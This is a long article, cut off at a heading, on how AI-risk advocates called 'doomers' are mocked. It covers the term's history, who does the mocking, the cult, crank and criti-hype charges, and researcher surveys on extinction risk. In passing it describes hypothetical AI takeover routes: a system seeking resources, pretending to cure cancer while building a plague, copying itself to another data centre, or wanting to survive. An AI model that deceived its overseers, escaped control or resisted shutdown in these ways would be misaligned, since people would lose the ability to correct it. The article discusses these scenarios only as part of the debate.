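# Ridicule of AI-Risk Advocates: How It Shapes Debate and Whether It Is a Hazard

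## Who is mocked, who mocks them, and what counts as ridicule

An AI-risk advocate is someone who argues in public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that this calls for action now. The worst outcome they have in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others have laughed at them for more than a decade, and "doomer", now a common name for them, is usually an insult. Ridicule here means making a person or claim an object of laughter or contempt, with or without an argument.

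A question about AI risk drew laughter at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter whose signatories saw profound risks to society in AI. She answered soberly and pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the room and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She replied that there was a comprehensive process in place. A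 little later she said the administration was "taking this very seriously", then thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. His fuller sentence, in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, was about the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances. Doocy left out that condition but did not overstate Yudkowsky's confidence, since Yudkowsky had added that he did not mean a remote chance. News outlets mostly covered the exchange as comedy. The headline of Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* included the words "Robot Apocalypse", and the *Independent* headlined its report *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher,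 2023).

Three weeks later, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, replied in *New Scientist* with *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (Krueger, 2023). He wrote that Jean-Pierre could not suppress her laughter at the question whether it is "crazy" to worry that everyone will die, and that "unfortunately, the answer is no". His account combines two separate moments. In the transcript, she laughs at Doocy's deadpan "does not sound good", and when he asks whether the idea is crazy, she turns to the official process. So she may have been laughing at the reporter more than at the worry. But Krueger was right that the question had gone unanswered, and he spent most of his article trying to answer it.

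Krueger's argument is typical of what AI-risk advocates claim. Human cognitive abilities let our species outcompete others for resources, and many of those species went extinct. AI systems that surpassed us could likewise deprive us of what we need, or displace people from the economy and, through manipulation, from politics. *Facing AI extinction*, one version of his article, uses incentives to answer the objection that humans would still be in charge, with AI as their tool. It argues that many people might deploy a system that was 99 per cent likely to bring them enormous wealth and power, even at a 1 per cent risk that it would escape their control and wipe out humanity. Disaster is very unlikely at those odds, but everyone else has good reason to object.

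### What "doomer" means

People use "doomer" for at least three views, and someone can hold one without the others.

- **Catastrophe is plausible enough to act on.** The people behind AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer from a group that wants the risk reduced, count many AI researchers and the heads of AI laboratories among those who think so.
- **Catastrophe is highly probable.** This is the view of Yudkowsky and others at MIRI.
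- **Development should pause or stop.** This is a view about policy, and it does not follow from either of the others.

A laboratory head who thinks extinction possible and builds AI systems anyway holds only the first view. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may want a complete halt because everyone's life is at stake, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent may oppose a halt because they believe less careful developers would carry on. Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, proposed separate terms for the two kinds of view. He sorted people by p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable: "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2 per cent, "AGI-wary" from about 2 to 20, "AGI-alarmed" from about 20 to 80, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at all kinds of task.) He proposed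 other terms for opinions on whether and when anyone should build AGI. None of these names has caught on, according to AISafety.info.

*Doomer* can also mean a fatalist, and Merriam-Webster leans towards this sense, defining the word as "an extreme pessimist", often one who believes that nothing can be done. That describes AI-risk advocates badly. Yudkowsky is among the gloomiest of them, yet in the article Doocy quoted he called for a worldwide moratorium on training large new models, which he would have little reason to want if he thought all effort futile. Even people close to the subject disagree on what the word means. *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post from within the community that worries about AI, describes how its author had assumed that the word meant a p(doom) of 80 per cent or more, then asked a few people at a party and found that their definitions differed. The sample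 is small, but the confusion is easy to believe. Some in that community would like to drop the word, and others use it without meaning to mock.

The word "doomer" is much older than the debate over AI risk. Merriam-Webster lists two earlier senses, a person who pronounces a legal sentence and a person who foretells bad outcomes, and illustrates the second with a line from a late sixteenth-century play. In the 2000s the word became established on internet forums about peak oil, the point after which world oil production declines for good. There it meant someone who believed that oil depletion would cause a severe recession or depression and then a Malthusian catastrophe, a population collapse due to lack of resources (Wiktionary, *doomer*). Some forum members willingly accepted the name, while others resented it. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, observed that many in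 his circle "chafe at the label", but admitted that plenty of them did have an apocalyptic bent.

The word "doomer" took on another meaning from a joke cartoon. Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018) recounts that an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted it on 16 September 2018. It showed the "Doomer", a depressed 23-year-old without hope, as a companion to an existing character called the "30 Year-Old Boomer". Merriam-Webster's editors think that "boomer", as in "OK boomer", probably shaped the modern use of "doomer". Writers on climate change soon adopted the word. By the time people applied it to AI, it suggested both a person who expects civilisation to collapse and a sad young man who has given up on his life, neither of which has anything to do with machine learning.

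AI-risk writers were talking about "doom" themselves before outsiders made "doomer" an insult. The shorthand p(doom) seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main forum of rationalism, a movement about better reasoning from which many advocates came. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, published a post called "Against a General Factor of Doom". OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, the open letter and Yudkowsky's article followed within weeks, and critics called the people behind them "doomers". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a column on a technology-policy site, dates from that period.

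### Who does the mocking

Most of the mockery comes from four groups that would agree on little: technology enthusiasts and investors, critics of AI's present harms, sceptical scientists, and politicians.

Enthusiasts and investors object to delaying AI because they expect it to do a great deal of good, and some also expect it to make them money. They therefore see a pause as harmful in itself. Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of the AI company Inflection, argued without mockery that the answer to our challenges is to accelerate technology rather than slow it. Haldar makes the case mockingly in *AI doomers will doom us*, a script that opens by claiming that the doomers are everywhere and "want to start blowing up stuff".

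People who work on present harms tend to distrust AI companies, and they complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage that is already happening. In *AI Risks*, written for the *New York Times*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2023) divided the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", and sided with the reformers on racist policing and on hiring software that marks women down. They described extinction fears with the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They also warned against dismissing the nightmare scenarios out of hand, a point some of their allies would not grant. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, made the same complaint with more exasperation, listing harms from fabricated court cases to faulty facial recognition.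 The lawyer and writer Matthew Butterick argued in *Domination* that an AI which picks targets for a human operator is already a killer robot in every sense that counts, and he titled the next part of his essay "OK doomer".

Sceptical scientists dispute the forecast. In the mid-2010s Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning, compared worry about out-of-control AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that existential dangers from AI will not be sudden, so people will see them coming and have time to change course. These are technical judgements, and either could be right. Krueger, who has worked among such colleagues since the early days of deep learning, thinks their scepticism comes mainly from the field's history. By 2012 the field had been through several rounds of failed hype, and most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to particular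 tasks such as driving and stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. When outsiders asked, Krueger recalls, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their fears science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. This is one participant's testimony, and he is on the other side of the dispute. It may explain the researchers' tone better than their opinion, since a researcher can have a good reason to doubt the danger and still have learned from colleagues to sneer at it.

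Politicians and their spokespeople mock AI-risk advocates for reasons that have less to do with AI. At the 2023 briefing, Jean-Pierre had a prepared answer about rights and safety but apparently none about extinction, and a laugh let her move on. In California, the aim was to defeat a bill. When the legislator Scott Wiener proposed to regulate AI in 2024, critics called the bill's prominent backers "AI doomers", according to an Ars Technica report that Merriam-Webster quotes as an example of usage. Rivalry with China is another reason. Those whom Schneier and Sanders call "warriors" see AI as an arms race, and anyone who sees it that way will think a pause means losing.

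### Telling ridicule from criticism

A single remark can make people laugh, misdescribe its target and also be correct. It helps to put four separate questions to it.

- Does it give a reason for thinking the claim false, weak or unimportant, and would that reason hold no matter who had made the claim? If so, it contains *criticism*.
- Does it invite laughter or contempt? If so, it is *ridicule*.
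- Would the people it describes recognise their own view? If it exaggerates some trait and lets the exaggeration stand in for what they think, it is a *caricature*.
- Does it make the claim seem not to need an answer, usually by pointing to the speaker's character, motive or associations? If so, it is *dismissive framing*.

The first question matters most: whether an advocate would still have something to reply to if the joke and the description of the speaker were removed. "Someone would just turn it off" passes this test because it is an objection that doesn't mention anyone's character. The blogger Sean Goedecke has replied to it that an AI capable of designing a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre. The laughter at the White House fails because nobody in the room offered a reason to think Yudkowsky wrong.

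The June 2023 blog post *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* is harder to classify. It describes the people behind these ideas as having "peculiar ways of thinking" and a habit of falling for the same bad ideas, and it advises readers against evaluating the ideas from scratch. The description isn't a joke, and it may be accurate about some of them. It is still dismissive framing, because a reader who followed the advice would judge the argument by the people who hold it. A speaker's record or financial interest is a fair reason to discount claims he asks others to take on trust, but it cannot show that an argument anyone can check is wrong.

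Techdirt's summary of spring 2023 has the demand for a six-month pause turning within days into "it's not enough, so data centers should be bombed". The line is funny, and it refers to something real. In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky had written of being willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike to enforce a worldwide moratorium against those who defied it. The summary leaves out the moratorium and the word "rogue", so it sounds like a call to bomb data centres in general. That makes it a caricature as well as ridicule, though the full proposal is alarming enough to criticize without distorting it.

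Haldar caricatures his opponents in his opening line, but he then argues against Yudkowsky's apparent readiness to risk a nuclear exchange, objecting that it means being "willing to actually doom humanity for real before it's theoretically doomed". The line is a good joke, but it is also an argument that a policy meant to prevent a speculative catastrophe could cause a familiar one. To answer it, an advocate would have to say how likely the policy is to start a war, how likely the AI disaster is without it, and why the second risk outweighs the first. Haldar's remark is therefore both ridicule and criticism, and advocates should answer it even though it is funny.

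### Timeline

- **April 2014:** Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark warn of AI's dangers in the press, a few months before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- **September 2018:** An anonymous 4chan user posts the "Doomer" cartoon.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause, in the first of two open letters on existential risk listed in Techdirt's *2023*.
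- **30 March 2023:** Reporters and the press secretary laugh at the White House briefing.
- **12 June 2023:** *Time* runs a cover story on AI titled "The End of Humanity".
- **2024:** Critics of Scott Wiener's California bill call its prominent backers "AI doomers".
- **July 2025:** Merriam-Webster's editors update their entry for "doomer", with AI as one of its examples.

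## Mockery of the person: fantasist, cultist, crank

Critics of AI-risk advocates often talk about the people rather than the danger. They describe advocates as fantasists who confuse films with forecasts, members of a doomsday cult, or cranks with whom nobody serious in the field agrees. Some of these descriptions have a basis in fact. They also encourage listeners to conclude that the danger is imaginary, which requires a separate argument even when the description is fair.

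### Science fiction

The usual comparison is with the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network called Skynet turns on humanity. Some AI researchers make it too. A team at University College London asked thousands of them what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* quotes one who did not fear a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" but did fear people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Another disliked that people see AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". A columnist in Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site, called AI doomerism "Silicon Valley's science-fiction fantasy".

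Advocates fear that a machine could do enormous harm without being hostile, so the films, in which Skynet is an enemy, give a poor picture of their concern. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar who distrusts most speculation about advanced AI, describes this scenario fairly in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). In his account, a program with wide control over the physical world might pursue the goal people gave it and do terrible damage on the way, because its reasoning is too simple to take their other interests into account. He even finds it plausible that engineers would hand critical tasks to powerful systems without adequate means of control. Someone who points out that computers feel no malice is therefore right, but hasn't addressed what advocates fear.

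Grba objects more strongly to the scenario in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an intelligent machine tries to take over. He sees no reason why software built for one goal would form the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Many advocates would agree, but they claim that resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them as a means. Grba also complains that Bostrom treats the possibility of superintelligence as obvious without explaining how it would emerge. That complaint is harder to answer because it concerns evidence rather than films.

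Whether a prediction resembles fiction has no bearing on whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, but many other things in his novels never happened. Fiction can still distort judgement. Grba argues that it "canonises" certain ideas regardless of their validity. People can easily picture a robot uprising because they have seen it in films, and what is easy to picture can feel likely. The remedy is to ignore that feeling and assess the argument, which people also fail to do when they dismiss a scenario because it reminds them of a film.

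The psychologist Steven Pinker has a better version of the charge. In a passage reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he complains that discussion of the AI threat draws on nothing "outside the theater of the imagination". He says advocates start with a couple of assumptions and add one doubtful assumption after another, so their ignorance grows with each step. An argument of this kind can sound reasonable at every step and still be improbable as a whole. If a conclusion needs five independent premises, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. With ten such premises it is about 11 per cent.

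But optimists need premises too. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests who discussed AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. If every premise had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the two kinds of argument would have nearly the same chance of holding, about 54 and 56 per cent. The calculation is crude, since premises are rarely independent and some conclusions can be reached by more than one route. In the study's example, Yann LeCun, a sceptical AI scientist, had three parallel routes to his conclusion that AI catastrophes are overstated and manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, relied on a single nested argument, and Pinker's objection is a real problem for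 arguments of that kind.

Koçak and colleagues also found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The two sides in the podcast's debate on extinction differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. This counts against the idea that advocates are fantasising about today's machines, although guests on one podcast may not be typical, and the researchers did not judge whose premises were true.

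Andrew Ng's 2015 comparison with overpopulation on Mars also sounds like a joke about science fiction, but it contains an argument that the problem is so far away that working on it now is a waste of time. That argument holds only if advanced AI is distant and preparation can wait until it is near. Since 2016, AI Impacts, the organisation behind *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when they expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year by which respondents thought this as likely as not was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 45 years away, and 2042 in the December 2024 survey, 18 years away.

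These dates are uncertain. When researchers in the 2024 survey were asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, they gave 2098, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the two answers. Still, by researchers' estimates, Ng's comparison was easier to defend in 2015 than it is now. Even in 2015, a 45-year wait was reassuring only if making such machines safe would take less time than that.

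### Cult or religion

In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, told Fox News that the dominant culture of the AI laboratories was effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and that many AI-risk advocates came from. Townhall quoted him calling it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". The comparison suggests that people believe in the danger because their group does, and that their predictions will prove false, as earlier predictions of the end of the world have.

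Sankar's main evidence was that the movement had been predicting disaster since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing". Grba traces the idea further back, to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it, and to Jack Good, a wartime codebreaker who set out a model of self-improving machines about twenty years later. Sankar is right that nobody could have got the worry from studying present-day systems. But an early prediction can still come true, and whether today's systems support this one depends on how they behave.

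He also treated people who want different things as one group. He described effective altruists as obsessed with creating "a machine god", which may describe someone who fears superintelligence and builds it anyway, but not someone who wants development to stop. Grba reports a similar joke that calls the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which human and machine intelligence merge to everyone's benefit. Some writers combine this hope of salvation with the fear of superintelligence, expecting either paradise or extinction depending on how the machines turn out, and their views look the most like a religion.

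The image has other sources in real life. Advocates from these movements read the same forums, go to the same parties and often depend on the same donors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that its backers have also supported campaigns on AI's existential risks. Pinker thinks bad reasoning is a risk for a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower". American authorities have also linked the Zizians, a small group from the fringes of rationalism, to several killings. The group's crimes are poor evidence about the movement as a whole, because it had fallen out with mainstream rationalists years before most of the violence. Still, they are some evidence that a community that prizes following an argument wherever it leads can attract people who reason their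 way to terrible acts.

Calling AI-risk advocates a cult exaggerates how closed their movement is. It is close-knit, with shared funders and some apocalyptic ideas, but its members disagree openly about its central doctrine, which cults do not usually tolerate. MIRI's leading figures think catastrophe is highly probable, while many others who warn of it do not. Grba himself grants that effective altruism and the academic study of existential risk are "not monolithic". Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think" and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. A critic may want better evidence than her word about her own organisation, but anyone can check whether she wrote the piece.

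### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if the description were entirely accurate, and everyone who feared AI had picked up the fear from friends, it would not follow that AI is safe. That inference is an example of the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a belief true or false by how people came to hold it. A man who thinks a bridge is unsafe because everyone at his church says so has a bad reason for his belief, but the bridge may still be unsafe.

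The origin of a belief does matter when we are relying on someone's word. Other people's belief in a claim is evidence for it only so far as they would be more likely to believe it if it were true than if it were false:

strength of the evidence = P(they believe it, if true) / P(they believe it, if false)

If members of a group would have a 90 per cent chance of believing in the danger whether or not it was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their belief gives an outsider no evidence either way. Their belief would count against the danger only if they were more likely to hold it when the danger was unreal, which would put the ratio below 1. So when the cult argument succeeds, it removes a reason for trusting the group but does not affect the arguments about the danger itself.

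For the same reason, it is fair to ask about friendships and funding. Agreement among ten people who all learned a view from one essay is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached it independently, and a donor can influence which questions researchers study without influencing their answers. The other side has the same problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "accelerationist" used as an insult alongside "doomer". The number of people who hold an opinion is weaker evidence for it when they adopted it from their group.

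A sensible response is to ask people outside the movement. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys reports the answers of researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023 their median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said such impacts had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the AI-safety community, so community members evidently did not produce the median.

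However, the people least likely to have absorbed the movement's views were also the least likely to have thought about the question. One of the answers that put them in this group was "I can't remember thinking about this". They may also not be wholly independent of the movement. Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has spread from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into more mainstream thinking about AI, and a researcher could pick up a number from the headlines without ever meeting an effective altruist.

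### Luddites and eccentrics

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to AI "alarmists". The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word now means someone who dislikes new technology. The label was a strange one for a group that included Elon Musk, whose companies were making electric cars and rockets.

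Other critics accuse AI-risk advocates of loving technology too much, which is incompatible with being a Luddite. Grba makes this complaint and points out that Bostrom's early definition of existential risk included failing to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. Karanam, who thinks fears of extinction get too much attention, says that many of the "doomers" are the same people who research and build AI systems. The Luddite label is more accurate about policy, since some advocates do want to stop a particular technology. But a person can oppose training larger AI models and be enthusiastic about vaccines, nuclear power and most other software.

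Mockery of advocates as eccentrics often targets Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a long and popular Harry Potter novel online. The writer Casey Mock, whom the AI scientist Gary Marcus quotes with approval, described the doomers' way of thinking as "closer to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction" than to research. This is unfair to the novel, which is mainly about scientific reasoning, but Mock also has a serious point. As Marcus presents it in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Mock thinks that advocates treat politics as stable and predictable and expect powerful people to respond sensibly to careful arguments. He argues that they imagined machines that disobey their makers but did not consider what an impulsive or malicious government would do with obedient ones.

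Advocates should take that objection seriously, particularly if their plans depend on governments behaving well. It is weaker as an argument against the danger, because reckless governments would seem to make an accident with AI more likely. Mock also claims that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception", but his example is something they failed to consider rather than a prediction they got wrong.

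Another charge is that the fear is really about male status, and that men who have done well by being clever dread a machine that would outrank them. Pinker's remark about brainpower comes close to this. There is little evidence either way, but AI Impacts found in 2023 that women generally expected less extreme outcomes from AI than men did, whether good or bad. If the men were simply anxious about their status, they should not have been more hopeful than the women as well as gloomier. The comparison is rough because only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted were women, and they took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate.

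### How fringe is the worry?

A crank is someone whose opinion hardly anyone competent shares. There are figures to consult on this charge, unlike that of "cultist", but the two best-known sets seem to contradict each other. Karanam reports that only 3 per cent of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as what worried them most. Half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, published in 2026, put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power at 10 per cent or more.

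| | UCL | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| When the researchers answered | Summer 2024 | December 2024 |
| What they were asked | What worries you most about AI? | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? |
| Form of answer | Their own words, which the team sorted by hand | A percentage |
| Number analysed | 3,718 answers | 1,580 respondents |
| Response rate | 4% | 10% |
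| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Both results can be true of the same people, because UCL asked people to choose one worry, while AI Impacts asked how large a particular risk was. If a hundred researchers all thought there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a near certainty that AI would flood the world with lies, they might all worry more about the lies. None of them would then choose extinction in UCL's survey, but their median answer to AI Impacts would be 10 per cent. Portfolio likewise argues that someone can think an extreme risk is far from negligible while other problems dominate their everyday concerns.

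AI Impacts' own data support this explanation. When it asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 per cent of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77 per cent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals. Both surveys therefore put misinformation well ahead of powerful AI with badly set goals, but AI Impacts found that nearly half of researchers were seriously concerned about the latter too.

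The UCL figure also looks less dramatic beside the others in its table. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 per cent of answers. Bias was at 4.5 per cent and privacy at 4.0, not far above existential risk, and nobody concludes from this that only cranks care about bias or privacy. The team counted "alignment and control" separately at 4.0 per cent and "disempowerment" at 1.0. Adding these to existential risk gives 8.4 per cent, or less if some answers fell under two headings. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Her article's title also says the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about the existential threat, but a question about people's single greatest worry cannot show that.

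There are other reasons for caution about UCL's result. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the team ran the survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts criticises the survey's low response rate, unclear criteria for choosing whom to invite and apparent exclusion of a fifth of completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending a rival survey, but anyone can compare the response rates.

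Someone who really believed there was a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would probably name it first, since it would be so much worse than anything else on the list. Researchers who didn't may worry more about harms that are certain or that they feel able to influence, or they may have had something milder than extinction in mind. Or many of them may have entered 10 per cent without believing it the way they believe that deepfakes exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he doubts whether most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis".

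Dietterich was speaking about the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The questions have barely changed since, so most criticisms of it still apply. He read the questions and declined to take part because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some told respondents to assume that machines better than people at everything would one day exist. That assumption does not appear in the three versions of the extinction question that AI Impacts has published. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey never specified how extinction would come about. This is a serious weakness, because two people who both answer 10 per cent may be imagining quite different events. AI Impacts accepts that it cannot tell how much of the probability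 respondents gave refers to literal extinction, and some evidence suggests the share is low.

The exact percentages people give for extinction don't deserve much trust, partly because the wording of the question can change the answers enormously. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. The reply is reasonable, but people who expect a catastrophe are also more likely to have thought hard about it.

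The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. Sceptics could decline to take part, as Dietterich did, and leave a gloomier sample. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and it reports that 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Margaret Mitchell, then an ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that junior researchers and people keen to be heard may be more likely to reply, and that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The 2024 survey probably also included too few people at the leading AI companies, since they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names.

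These problems can distort the result only so far. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and pooled 1,489 researchers' answers to the extinction question, and that 51 per cent of those researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more. That is about 760 published AI researchers. Even if everyone who did not reply thinks the danger absurd, those 760 are still roughly 4 per cent of the people invited. The true share could be anywhere from 4 per cent to well over half, and even 760 people are too many to be a handful of cranks.

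Other surveys support the same conclusion less directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, which is terrible but far short of extinction. In an October 2026 poll by the news outlet Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. The poll had 103 respondents, too few to support fine distinctions.

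Lists of eminent people who are worried about AI count against the word "crank", though they are weaker evidence than surveys because they don't show how many experts are not worried. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed, puts the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

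Whether a "doomer" is on the fringe depends on which view the word refers to. The view that catastrophe is plausible enough to act on is common among AI researchers, and 72 per cent of those in the 2024 survey wanted more research on AI safety. Yudkowsky's near certainty is far above both the median and the mean of researchers' estimates. Those estimates also vary widely, with a quarter of researchers putting the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That is a fair complaint from someone looking for an expert consensus to defer to, but it gives no more support to people who are sure there is no danger than to people who are sure of disaster.

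AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34 per cent, the current pace by 29 per cent and a slower pace by 34 per cent. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

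## Mockery of motive: hype, distraction and self-interest

Critics can accept that AI-risk advocates are sane and well informed but still suspect them of having something to gain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and said publicly that people in the industry sincerely feared AI could kill everyone within a few years. Wonkette (2026), a satirical politics site, replied that everyone must now treat madness as legitimate, "so long as that madness makes stock lines go up up up".

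Other critics don't question the advocates' honesty but complain that their warnings have accidentally helped AI companies, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, or that frightened governments will write rules that suit the largest firms. None of these charges, if true, would settle whether AI is dangerous, but some would be reasons to trust certain speakers less, and others would be reasons for advocates to change what they say.

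### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in a 2021 post called "You're Doing It Wrong". The word means criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them in the form of warnings. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised the post and described criti-hype as work that magnifies "the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on the hype of the technology's promoters.

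One of Vinsel's targets was Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Harris claimed in the film *The Social Dilemma* that two billion people would have thoughts they did not intend to have because of decisions by social-media designers. According to Techdirt, Vinsel pointed out that Harris gave no evidence that designers can do this. Harris meant to damage the social-media companies, but he was repeating what they tell advertisers. The journalist Joseph Bernstein asked what could appeal to an advertiser more than "a machine that can persuade anyone of anything".

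Vinsel was accusing critics of credulity, which requires no connection with the company. Quanta Magazine (2026) makes a similar complaint about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an audience at Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". The magazine calls such scary stories perhaps the best advertising that money can't buy.

By 2026 some people were using "criti-hype" differently. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" and applies it to Coxon and his former colleagues. This is a more serious accusation because it includes a motive. To prove the accusation against Harari, a critic only has to show that his claims about AI are exaggerated, but for Coxon the critic also has to show that he made his claims to promote the technology.

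In both uses, "criti-hype" presupposes that the danger is imaginary or exaggerated, so anyone who uses the word needs separate evidence for that. If an AI system can do what a warning describes, the person who repeats the warning is simply a critic. Jones lists failed predictions by technology executives: Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk once promised a man on Mars within ten. These are good reasons to distrust executives' forecasts about their own products. They are less relevant to a researcher who has just left a company, and most of the predictions were promises rather than warnings.

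### Fear as advertising

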